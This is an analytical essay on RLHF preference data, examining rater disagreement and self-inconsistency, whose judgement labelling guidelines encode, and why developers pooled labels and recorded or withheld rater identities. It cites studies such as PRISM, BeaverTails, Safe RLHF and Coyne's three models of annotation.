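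The models were poor at distinguishing contested comparisons from agreed ones. One model, trained on the combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 0.86 apart when most of them saw a tie. On diverging comparisons the gap was 1.22, almost exactly halfway between. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on diverging comparisons as akin to those on agreed ones, but that description fits better for comparisons with strong preferences on both sides, where the gap was 1.34. A reward model that produces such a gap rewards the policy for taking one side of a dispute nearly as much as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

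The labels did contain the missing information. When the researchers trained a model on all the labels to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, it separated contested comparisons from agreed ones better than standard reward models did. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random contested comparison as more contested than a random agreed one, was 0.16 higher.

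### Raters who contradict themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans, asked about the same political issue at different times, gave answers that were close to random. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some preference data has the same problem. They looked for raters who had unknowingly repeated a question.

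One analysis of PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, found 44 cases where the same person gave the same response to the same prompt from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The analysis attributed 25 of the 44 cases to content about which nobody could have a real preference, and another 14 to a conflict between two reasonable standards. For instance, one rater scored a noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

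These cases show that raters contradict themselves, but not how often, because the authors chose the cases for their inconsistency. In the paper's wider count, 136 of 683 pairs with near-identical prompts (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses. In the rest, the rater was scoring two different answers and may have been right to score them differently.

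The paper's second dataset is *PluriHarms* (2026), in which raters in the United States scored the harmfulness of English prompts from 0 to 100. It has no repeated prompts, so the paper uses three pairs that it treats as equivalent in meaning. A rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels with the automatic shutdown suppressed. Raters as a whole also scored the first version 15 points higher, so perhaps it sounded more dangerous.

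Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how inconsistent raters affect a majority verdict. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme, relative to random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. They simulated panels of five raters, called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50, and repeated this without the less consistent half. They report that this changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

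That figure needs careful handling, partly because the consistency measure does not use repeated questions. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a stalker's will tend to look less consistent than one who gives both 90, though the first has arguably read the prompts more closely. The count of flipped verdicts is also unclear. In the appendix, 17 prompts change their label when only the consistent raters vote, and 11 change when only the inconsistent ones do. The headline 18.6% may add the two experiments together, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts and 28 is 18.6% of about 150. The paper leaves open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

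Scores on a 100-point scale are probably less stable than choices between two responses. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 before settling on comparisons. They found that two good raters would use the scale differently and scores drifted during training as raters got used to better text. A rater who scores the same greeting 10 and later 100 might still pick it over a rude reply both times.

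Other results from the same harm ratings point towards differences in taste. *PluriHarms* found that models adapted to individual raters predicted their scores significantly better than models that aimed at the consensus. That could not happen if raters differed only by chance, because a model can only adapt to a pattern that persists from one answer to the next. The raters who contradicted themselves over the reactor evidently also had lasting views. The inconsistent raters did not belong to any recognisable type either, since age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested explained almost none of the variation. In most groups, each rater is probably somewhat unreliable and somewhat different from the others.

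### Questions without one best answer

Some disagreement comes from the question raters are asked. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their raters often had to choose among four flawed summaries. One might omit an important point while another got a detail wrong, and the instructions did not specify how to weigh the two errors. Honest raters found it hard to be consistent, as did the researchers themselves, who wrote that they were "epistemically uneasy" about reporting their own labels as results.

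This was the background to their remark that collecting more labels and averaging them would not resolve the ambiguity. Averaging does correct random slips. But if people weigh omissions and inaccuracies differently, the average only reflects how this group of raters happens to weigh them, and an even split produces no winner however many people vote. Asking raters to describe the faults avoids this problem, because two people who disagree about the worst fault in a summary may still accept that the other has found a fault.

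Forced choices are just as awkward when both responses are good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The study used 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects, with three responses to each. Three of the 20 Malaysian participants judged each prompt and could mark any number of responses as acceptable. For 85 of the prompts, or 79%, at least two responses were each approved by two or more people. The paper calls the runners-up a hidden consensus that disappears when a developer keeps only the winner.

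The 79% is not very informative, because participants approving responses at random, at their overall rate, would produce about the same figure. They approved of 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each approval were an independent draw with that probability, at least two of three people would approve of a given response 72% of the time, and at least two of the three responses to a prompt would get that majority 80% of the time. Requiring unanimous approval doesn't change this much, since 21.5% of prompts had two or more unanimously approved responses and chance alone would give about 18%. Evidence that particular responses appealed to particular cultural viewpoints has to come from the participants' written reasons, and the paper presents a few examples of these.

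The sample is also small, and the paper does not present it as an estimate for Malaysia. Prompts were assigned at random, so a question about Sabah might have gone to three people from Kuala Lumpur. The paper's target, a procedure that keeps only the top response, is cruder than a reward model, which scores every response and can rate the second-best almost as high as the best.

Still, the format can show that a participant finds several responses acceptable, which a forced choice hides. In 70% of cases, a participant approved of more than one response to the same prompt. This does not show which response they would have chosen if forced to, because people can find two answers acceptable and still reliably prefer one. But if many comparisons in an RLHF dataset pair two acceptable answers, some of the disagreement in it will be about very little, and the policy will be hardly any worse whichever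 answer the reward model scores higher. Disagreement over whether to refuse a request matters more, but an agreement rate counts both kinds the same.

### What the teams could infer

The teams could infer from their figures that their raters had a good deal in common. Every agreement rate was above chance, and the gain from voting in the 2020 data shows that many comparisons had a majority favourite. A reward model fitted to everyone's labels would therefore learn something that most of the raters wanted. But the teams could not infer that a rater in the minority had made a mistake, or that information about who the rater was would not improve a reward model's predictions.

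The teams do not appear to have made that inference, either. All four papers treat agreement as a check on data quality. OpenAI pooled its raters when their kappa was 0.17 and again when it was 0.45. Anthropic pooled its raters at 63% agreement after calling the figure poor. No team named a rate below which it would have modelled raters separately, and the agreement rate seems unlikely to have had much influence on the decision to pool.

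Measuring how often raters agree with their own earlier answers would have been cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost of a typical project. The 2019 team could have sent some of its repeated queries back to the same person. The 2020 team kept its good raters for the whole project, so it could have asked them to judge some items again months later.

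Asking raters to judge the same comparisons twice would have helped show whether pooling had a principled justification. If raters had contradicted themselves about as often as they contradicted each other, a reward model would have had little to learn from their identities, and pooling would have been sensible even if labels had been free and each had carried a rater ID. If raters had given the same answers again, their disagreements with each other would have been information about the raters, which pooling would have discarded.

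## Labelling guidelines and whose judgement they carry

If raters are asked to apply someone else's judgement, they can answer consistently and still be wrong. An examiner who always marks harshly has a settled view of what makes a good essay, but the exam board wants its own view applied and will adjust the marks. If RLHF raters are in the same position, even lasting differences between them are errors, and developers have a good reason to average them away. This is the strongest principled case for pooling ratings, and it depends on what developers asked raters to do.

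### The designers' standard

The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer wants a model that meets the developer's own standard of a good response.
2. The developer cannot judge enough responses itself, so it hires raters and instructs them to apply that standard.
3. When a rater's choice departs from the standard, the choice is a mistake, even if the rater would make it again.
4. Mistakes by different raters partly cancel out, so one reward model fitted to everybody's labels comes closer to the standard than a model of any single rater.

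This argument would hold even if labels were cheap and came with rater identifiers, because neither changes whose standard the model should meet. None of the five early papers sets out the argument in full, but Stiennon and colleagues state its starting points. They define their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired raters because they had limited capacity to make the comparisons themselves. They were also reacting to the 2019 project, whose raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor.

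The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early raters, then drafted instructions. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Afterwards, the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements by video call. To detect drift in the raters' criteria, they included one fixed type of comparison in most batches and checked that the raters' preferences on it stayed constant.

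Much of the standard was never written down. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and give more weight to those near the top. They give no firm rule for trading one quality off against another, and say this is "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Using feedback to correct raters in this way makes sense only if the researchers' choices are the right answers.

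Ouyang and colleagues likewise acknowledge of InstructGPT that "We are aligning to our preferences", because the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room with their deliberately small team of raters. They screened applicants on four criteria. The first two were agreement with the researchers' own answers when flagging sensitive text and when ranking model responses, each with a soft cutoff of 75%. The third was the quality of written replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. For the fourth, applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The 75% cutoff was demanding, since two researchers in the summarisation project had agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

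The researchers also changed the raters' instructions between training and evaluation. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations. When comparing a helpful but risky answer with a cautious one, the same conscientious rater might therefore choose the risky answer in training and the cautious one in evaluation, only because her instructions had changed.

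### Gaps in the argument

Even if the argument is sound, it supports having a single target and doesn't justify discarding rater identities. Suppose one rater matches the researchers' judgement on 80% of comparisons and another on 65%, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the better rater is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, against 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13), but a pooled reward model treats the disagreement as a tie. A developer who kept the identities could give the better rater more weight. Ghafouri and colleagues cite work on modelling raters' reliability dating back to 1979.

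The summarisation team used raters' identities, but only for testing. For each rater, it calculated how confident a choice had to be to match the researchers' choice 80% of the time on average, then selected reward models using only labels above that threshold. It could also have given labels below that threshold less weight in training.

The weakest step is treating a departure from the standard as a mistake, because the standard was still changing while the raters worked. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the project as they better understood what they wanted to measure, and they fixed confusing or inconsistent passages. Faulty instructions probably caused some of the apparent mistakes. A label could also be correct under one version of the instructions and wrong under the next.

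Stiennon and colleagues describe a comparison with no obvious right answer, which they picked for its difficulty. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on wedding dresses, and that her bridal party is hard to get together. One summary covers both the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The instructions put essence above accuracy, which may favour the broader summary, but also warn that there are no hard and fast rules. Either choice can be counted as a mistake only after the researchers decide which summary they prefer.

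In InstructGPT's final evaluations, the researchers left some of these decisions to the raters. The guiding principle for borderline cases was to choose the response the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant. Two raters can both follow that principle and choose different responses.

### Raters who interpreted the terms themselves

Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, writing that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what the words mean. They gave some guidance, such as telling crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". They selected people by spot-checking their writing rather than for agreeing with the researchers, guessing that those who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They banned only a small number, for very low-quality work.

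The designers'-standard argument gives no reason to pool labels like these, because a crowdworker who reads "helpful" in her own way has not departed from any standard she was given, but Anthropic pooled them anyway. Bai and colleagues give an economic reason for their approach to data collection. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a return comparable to a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering.

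The wisdom of the crowd can justify averaging if each comparison has a right answer, raters find it more often than not, and their mistakes are independent. Averaging probably did remove some error at Anthropic, whose largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Anthropic's reward models also chose the intended answer 86% of the time on comparisons the company had written earlier to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group had reported a mean of 75% for people. Anthropic decided the intended answers, but the crowdworkers had evidently passed on much of that standard without having it spelled out for them.

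Averaging ratings cannot remove mistakes that raters share. On that same test, the reward model was confidently wrong three times, each time preferring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading content to an honest admission of ignorance. This may be because people wrote these answers, while the reward model was trained only on text written by models. But the crowdworkers had a similar weakness. The team did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Adding more raters who don't click the links would only strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer.

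OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whose judgement the labels carried but still trained the same kind of reward model. The designers' standard may explain why OpenAI was comfortable pooling annotators' labels, but it can't explain why both companies did.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) calls these views of a rater's job extension, evidence and authority. Raters who extend the designers' judgement answer as the designers would, and the designers are free to overrule them. Raters who supply evidence tell the designers something they don't already know, either about a fact (is this dose correct?) or about a community's views (would most people here find this offensive?), so it would be irrational to ignore them. Raters with authority resemble a small legislature. Their answers count because of whom they represent,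 and the designers have a reason to act on those answers even when unconvinced.

Coyne argues that each role calls for a different pipeline.

| Role | Whom to select | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Designers' own labels; agreement between raters | Usually one winner per comparison, with disagreement treated as noise |
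| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters | Usually one winner per comparison |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | The share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | A fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

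Coyne classifies OpenAI's three language-model papers as extension and Anthropic's as evidence. Pooling raters' labels suits both if each comparison has one right answer. It can also suit evidence about a community's views, because a reward model trained on single labels learns roughly what share of the raters prefer each response. But that share reflects the community's views only if the raters resemble the community, and neither company chose its raters for that resemblance.

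Authority is the hardest role to reconcile with the early pipelines. Even under simple majority rule, each person should have one vote, but pooling gives a rater one vote per comparison. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". Authority requires raters to judge independently, and screening them for agreement, training them on worked examples and overruling their answers all suppress that independence. Coyne warns that a developer could present its raters as independent judges while steering their answers, and so appear less responsible than it is. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this by saying openly that they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group of people, including themselves.

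Some of Coyne's criticisms of the early papers are less convincing. He thinks OpenAI confused two roles when it asked applicants for which groups they could recognise sensitive speech, because this treats applicants as sources of evidence. But he accepts that designers may want raters to track something beyond the designers' own opinions, such as what a community finds offensive. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The real tension is that they tested for this partly by comparing applicants' flags for sensitive speech with their own. Coyne also says that Anthropic diluted its crowdworkers' judgement by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, but Bai and colleagues describe the Slack channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

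Coyne's point about vague instructions is stronger. A rater asked to check that a response is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, her own understanding or the community's. If raters resolve this differently, the reward model averages answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this partly explains the low agreement rates in RLHF. He recommends splitting the task by type of question, so that designers can settle matters of style by their own taste, people with relevant knowledge check facts, and a representative group decides how the model handles political controversy.

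### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

Researchers who train text classifiers had already faced the problem of unclear instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish between descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own views, and prescriptive labelling, in which they apply one belief that the designers have written down. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets had followed neither approach consistently.

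Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20 and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

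| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. It is low in two of the groups because one label was much more common than the other, which makes chance agreement likely. Detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 points, while the short definition made no real difference. The control group also disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their own opinions. Apparently, people asked to apply a standard fall back on their personal views when it is only briefly defined.

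This matters for the claim that early RLHF raters were applying the designers' standard. OpenAI's instructions were fuller than a short definition, but they left the hardest trade-offs to practice or to the rater's best judgement. The raters' agreement of about 73% looks closer to the control group's result than to the result with detailed guidelines. The comparison is loose, because choosing the better of two responses is a different task from spotting hate speech, and no guideline could rank every possible pair.

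Röttger and colleagues also treat disagreement under prescriptive labelling as a reason to act. The designers need to find out whether someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. To do that, they need to know which guideline the rater had in mind. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that the usual way of collecting labels loses this information. An RLHF comparison records which summary the rater preferred, but not whether the reason was accuracy or brevity. Pooling the labels then averages raters' mistakes together with faults in the guidelines.

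### How much instructions raised agreement

Two projects at Peking University changed the instructions for judging chatbot answers and reported what happened to agreement. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of answers to provocative questions. Their data-labelling contractor selected 70 people from a pool of about 200, all of whom had matched the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test. The researchers still rejected every batch of labels for the first two weeks. They disagreed with the raters about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, including whether it has to be correct and how it should treat subjects like gun control.

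The team then split the task into two steps. Raters first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. Over two months, agreement in quality inspections rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues attribute an increase of about 15% to the split. The rest may have come from practice, almost daily discussions, or the pressure of a contract that let the researchers reject any batch with less than 90% agreement.

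All these percentages measure how often the research team agreed with the raters. In the project's larger dataset, the raters agreed with each other 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 61% on which was more harmless. If two raters each match the researchers on 90% of two-way choices, they can disagree with each other on at most 20%, because one of them must also disagree with the researchers each time. The safety figure is consistent with that limit, but the raters disagreed on nearly 40% of the rankings. Probably either the researchers accepted any ranking that looked reasonable during inspections, or the inspection figures mainly reflect the safety labels. The new instructions may have given the raters a shared view of what is safe, but not of which answer is better.

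*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared asking raters about helpfulness and safety separately with asking for one overall preference. Raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements they inspected, but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

One of the paper's examples suggests why. Asked how to become a serial killer, a model can either give a full answer or refuse and explain the legal risks. Raters can agree that the full answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer, yet disagree about which is better overall because they weigh the two qualities differently. If raters judge each quality separately, they don't have to weigh one against the other. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained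 the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The designers set that limit, so they made the trade-off instead of the raters.

The increase in agreement is also modest. Raters in *BeaverTails* used the same two-stage scheme and agreed on helpfulness 62% of the time, seven points less than in *Safe RLHF*. That difference is as large as the gain from splitting the question.

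### Better labels or more conformity

If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, then quality means agreement with the designers. The *BeaverTails* guidelines show how particular that judgement can be. In one example, a model asked what happened on January 6th replied that Ukraine had held a presidential election on that date in 2021. The guidelines class this false answer as safe because the error does not involve safety, law or morality, yet they class strong subjective opinions on political topics as unsafe. If a rater had labelled the answer unsafe because she considered false history harmful, the quality inspectors would have marked her wrong and the agreement rate would have fallen. Agreement near 90% shows that the raters had learned the researchers' rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules are good.

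When raters' labels are meant to show what people prefer, training the raters to agree can spoil that evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored a correct factual explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another, and they argue that no labelling protocol can recover a preference that does not exist. A rule such as "prefer the shorter explanation" might make this rater consistent, which is fine if the developer wants predictable behaviour. But if the developer wants to know what people prefer, the rater's scores would only measure how well she follows the rule.

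A better test is whether more consistent labels produce a better model. Dai and colleagues trained one policy on the overall preferences and another on the separate judgements. GPT-4 judged that the first policy had become notably more helpful, but that its harmlessness had improved much less than the second's. The two policies also differed in their training algorithm. Combining the separate scores with fixed weights gave worse results than the researchers' own method, so some of the benefit came from the algorithm rather than the labels.

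There is less evidence for selecting raters for agreement. Dropping the raters who agreed least with OpenAI's researchers did not improve the summarisation reward model, and Anthropic did well on its own test without filtering for agreement. On this limited evidence, getting agreement by asking a clearer question seems more valuable than getting it by choosing people who already think like the researchers.

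### Written principles and AI feedback

A developer that can write down its standard in enough detail may not need raters to apply it. DeepMind moved in this direction in 2022 when, according to Coyne, it asked raters whether responses broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Ji and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report disclosed the use of rule-based reward models for safety. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people choose a list of principles and a language model applies them to responses. Coyne, writing in 2026, calls AI feedback a major new trend and cites early studies in which it did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost.

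If raters only apply the designers' judgement, a developer loses nothing by switching to AI feedback that is cheaper and applies that judgement equally well. Human raters are harder to replace when they have knowledge that neither the designers nor the model can provide, or when the developer wants the public to have a say.

In Constitutional AI, people choose principles instead of choosing between responses. Coyne thinks these principles carry more of the designers' preferences than a thin instruction like "avoid harmfulness" does, but the model still draws on its pretraining text to interpret them. In his terms, choosing the principles is extension, while the model's interpretation provides something closer to evidence about how people use the words. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen for qualities such as representativeness selects the principles, so the model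 extends that group's judgement instead of the designers'.

When a single model makes all the comparisons, there are no rater identities to keep or discard. People's disagreements enter earlier, through the choice of principles and the pretraining text, whose many writers used words like "harmful" in different ways. A developer who wanted to preserve those disagreements would need to record who supported each principle, since an identifier on each label would only identify the model.

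## Rater identities that were recorded, withheld or unused

The early teams at OpenAI and Anthropic could tell their raters apart, and did so for several purposes other than training the reward model, so missing identities do not explain why they pooled the labels. Outsiders who download Anthropic's preference data do lack those identities, and research on newer methods often starts from that situation. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, write that in many real settings identities are unavailable, anonymised or impossible to match reliably to labels.

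### Identities inside the companies

Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI's summarisation team, built their own labelling website, where every rater created a profile. They used the profiles to send different comparisons to different people, and could easily move the answers into a central database of all their human data. They also needed to know who gave each label so they could set a confidence threshold for each rater, show raters where they disagreed with others and fire the weakest workers.

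The InstructGPT team must also have known which rater produced each label, because it tested reward models on held-out groups of raters. Sorting data by person was evidently routine for the team, which also took at most 200 prompts from any one customer ID and never split a customer's prompts between the training and test data.

Anthropic collected most of its comparisons on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports that the platform automatically attaches a worker ID to survey responses. Anthropic's researchers must have used such records to identify the roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data.

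The evidence for OpenAI's 2019 project is more limited because Scale AI managed the raters. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites the project as an example of work in which the reward learner has access to rater identifiers.

### What outsiders can see

OpenAI also published the raters' identities in coded form. Each comparison that Stiennon and colleagues released includes the Reddit post, the two summaries, the name of the model or other source behind each summary, the rater's choice and confidence, and sometimes the notes the rater wrote on each summary before seeing the post. A "worker" field identifies the rater by a string of letters and digits. The string hides the rater's name but links that person's labels, so anyone who downloaded the data could have trained a reward model that distinguished between raters. *RLHF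 from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) did this for the five busiest workers.

Anthropic's preference data has no field for the rater's identity. According to the description Anthropic published with the files, each line holds only two texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The data also omits the strength of each preference, although the crowdworkers' interface recorded it.

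The same repository contains a second dataset, in which people tried to provoke an AI assistant into harmful behaviour (known as red teaming) and rated how well they had succeeded. Here Anthropic did include an arbitrary code for each person and recorded whether they came from Mechanical Turk or Upwork. The accompanying paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), reports that about 50 of roughly 300 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and that some workers were much better at it than others. The researchers used the codes to control for both differences in a repeat of their analysis, and the main results held.

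| Dataset | Raters per item | Rater code published | Demographic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Usually one | Yes | Totals for 21 raters |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | One | No | Totals only |
| Anthropic red teaming | One | Yes | Totals for 115 of 324 raters |
| PRISM | One | Yes | Linked to each person |

PRISM records the most about its raters. Li and colleagues show one participant's record, which gives her age range, gender, education, employment, marital status and level of English, along with her own description of her values and of what she expects from an AI assistant.

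MultiPref and HelpSteer2 collected several labels per item. *ResponseRank* sorted MultiPref's labels by annotator. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer2's individual scores to match the two scores each rater gave within a pair, but that doesn't require an ID that links a rater's scores across pairs. A dataset can therefore keep every label without letting researchers study a single rater's preferences.

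### Reasons for withholding identities

Privacy is the best-documented reason for withholding rater identities. Google's paper on its dialogue model, *LaMDA* (2022), reports that the team de-identified its data to protect participants. The team could then no longer tell which entries belonged to the same person, so several volunteers who had joined more than one session are counted twice in the demographic table.

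Anonymous surveys are another documented cause, though they affect only demographic information. Stiennon and colleagues made their survey optional and anonymous, and assured raters that the results would not affect hiring or firing. Anthropic's red-teaming survey was also anonymous, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* acknowledges that the researchers therefore could not examine whether people's backgrounds affected their attacks.

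The anonymity was useful because workers who distrust a survey may give false answers. Huang and colleagues analysed responses from 148 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 52% said that questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully and 42% said the same about gender. A developer who demanded these details under each worker's ID might collect false answers. Codes avoid this problem because they group a person's choices without relying on what that person reports about herself.

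When a dataset identifies raters by code but omits their demographics, a developer can estimate each rater's preferences, check their reliability and keep the most active raters from dominating the reward model. But the developer cannot give more weight to raters from a particular community, an option the InstructGPT team had raised.

Anthropic's reason for leaving the codes out of its preference data is not documented, but it may have been to protect workers' privacy. A Mechanical Turk worker's ID covers all of her activity on Amazon, and Huang and colleagues warn that searching for it online can turn up her full name, photographs and product reviews. Requesters commonly delete the IDs before they analyse their data, and Anthropic may have done the same. It could also have easily avoided the risk by replacing each ID with an arbitrary code, as it did for the red-teaming data from the same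 platform.

Arbitrary codes are not perfectly safe either. In *Putting Privacy to the Test* (2026), a research team had one of its members try to identify freelancers in its data before publication. The member identified some of them and linked them to their performance in the study and to personal details that were not on their public profiles. The team then separated demographics from the rest of the data and reported them only as group summaries. This lost the team little because it was not studying how an individual's background related to performance. But researchers who want to know whose preferences a reward model has learned need to keep demographics linked to the rest of each rater's data.

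Preference data carries a similar risk. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model, and a code for each worker would link everything that person wrote, including any remarks about their job or family. This concern may have influenced the company, but that is a guess, and the red-teaming transcripts pose the same problem.

Contracts with labelling firms may be another reason, though this is unconfirmed. A firm might not want a client to publish data showing how each of its workers performed. But OpenAI recruited some of its summarisation raters through two such firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and still released the codes, so contracts did not always prevent this.

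These reasons all concern what a company shows to outsiders, and they are weak reasons not to use a rater's code internally. A team that can look up a rater's record to decide whether to keep employing her can also include her code in a reward model's input.

### Labels per rater

Even with the codes, a developer needs enough labels from each rater. If 40 people had shared InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts equally, each would have ranked 825. The actual split is unknown, but the split in the 2020 data was far from equal. Li and colleagues counted the training comparisons made by the 40 busiest workers, excluding those that involved certain kinds of model or human-written summaries. The top ten made 23,299, or about 2,300 each, and the next thirty made 14,766, or about 490 each. Without that exclusion, the fifth-busiest worker alone judged 5,373 comparisons, according to *RLHF from Heterogeneous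 Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*.

A rater's 825 answers are enough to estimate how often she picks the shorter of two responses to within about 3.5 percentage points. Training a reward model takes more data. In the summarisation experiments, each halving of the training data reduced accuracy by about 1.1 points, and going from 33,000 prompts to 825 takes a little over five halvings. A separate reward model for each InstructGPT rater would therefore be roughly six points less accurate, before any gain from fitting that rater's preferences. The estimate is rough because the summarisation team never trained on fewer than 8,000 comparisons.

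The usual remedy is to let raters share what they have in common. Statisticians do this by mixing each person's own average with everybody's:

estimate = k × (her rate) + (1 − k) × (rate for all raters), where k = n / (n + v/t)

Here n is the number of labels the rater has given, v is the variance of a single choice (0.25 for an even split) and t is the variance between raters' true rates. If raters differ by about ten percentage points, t is 0.01 and v/t is 25. With 825 labels, k is 0.97, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the rater's own labels.

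When a rater's taste depends on the task, estimates for rare tasks have to rely more on other raters' choices. About 46% of InstructGPT's customer prompts asked the model to generate text, and 1.9% asked it to extract information from a text. An average rater would have ranked responses to about 376 generation prompts and 16 extraction prompts, so k, the weight given to her own choices, would be 0.94 for generation but only 0.39 for extraction. If she picked the shorter response in 12 of the 16 extraction cases while raters as a whole did so half the time, the best estimate of her true rate would be 60%, compared with the 75% observed.

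Li and colleagues do something similar with a neural network. They represent each rater by a set of numbers that combines a part common to everyone with a personal offset, and they learn both from the comparisons. If every offset is zero, the model reduces to ordinary pooling. The model can still use the common part for a rater with few labels, and it uses only that part for a newcomer. When they removed the common part in one test, accuracy fell from 91% to 89%, and it rose more slowly during training. The raters' tastes in that test were artificial, though. The researchers relabelled the comparisons of ten real OpenAI workers so that seven always favoured the longer summary and three the shorter, a much simpler pattern than real people would show.

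Most prompts also had only one rater, which makes it hard to separate a rater's taste from the prompts they received. Suppose one rater picks the longer response 70% of the time and another 50%. They may have different tastes, or the first may have received more questions that need a long answer. If the developer assigns prompts at random, the mix of prompts evens out across raters as the labels add up. Otherwise, some prompts need more than one rater, because when two people disagree about the same pair of responses, the cause can only be taste or a mistake. A model that learns from all raters how the topic affects the choice can correct for some of the imbalance, but it has little data for separating taste from topic when one person rated almost all the prompts on that topic.

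In OpenAI's summarisation data, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the fifth-busiest worker should have judged between about 540 and 1,070 comparisons that others could also have seen. Raters are harder to compare in Anthropic's data. The crowdworkers chose their own topics, and each conversation developed from the replies one person picked, so even with codes identifying the workers, it would be difficult to separate a worker's taste from the subjects she liked to discuss.

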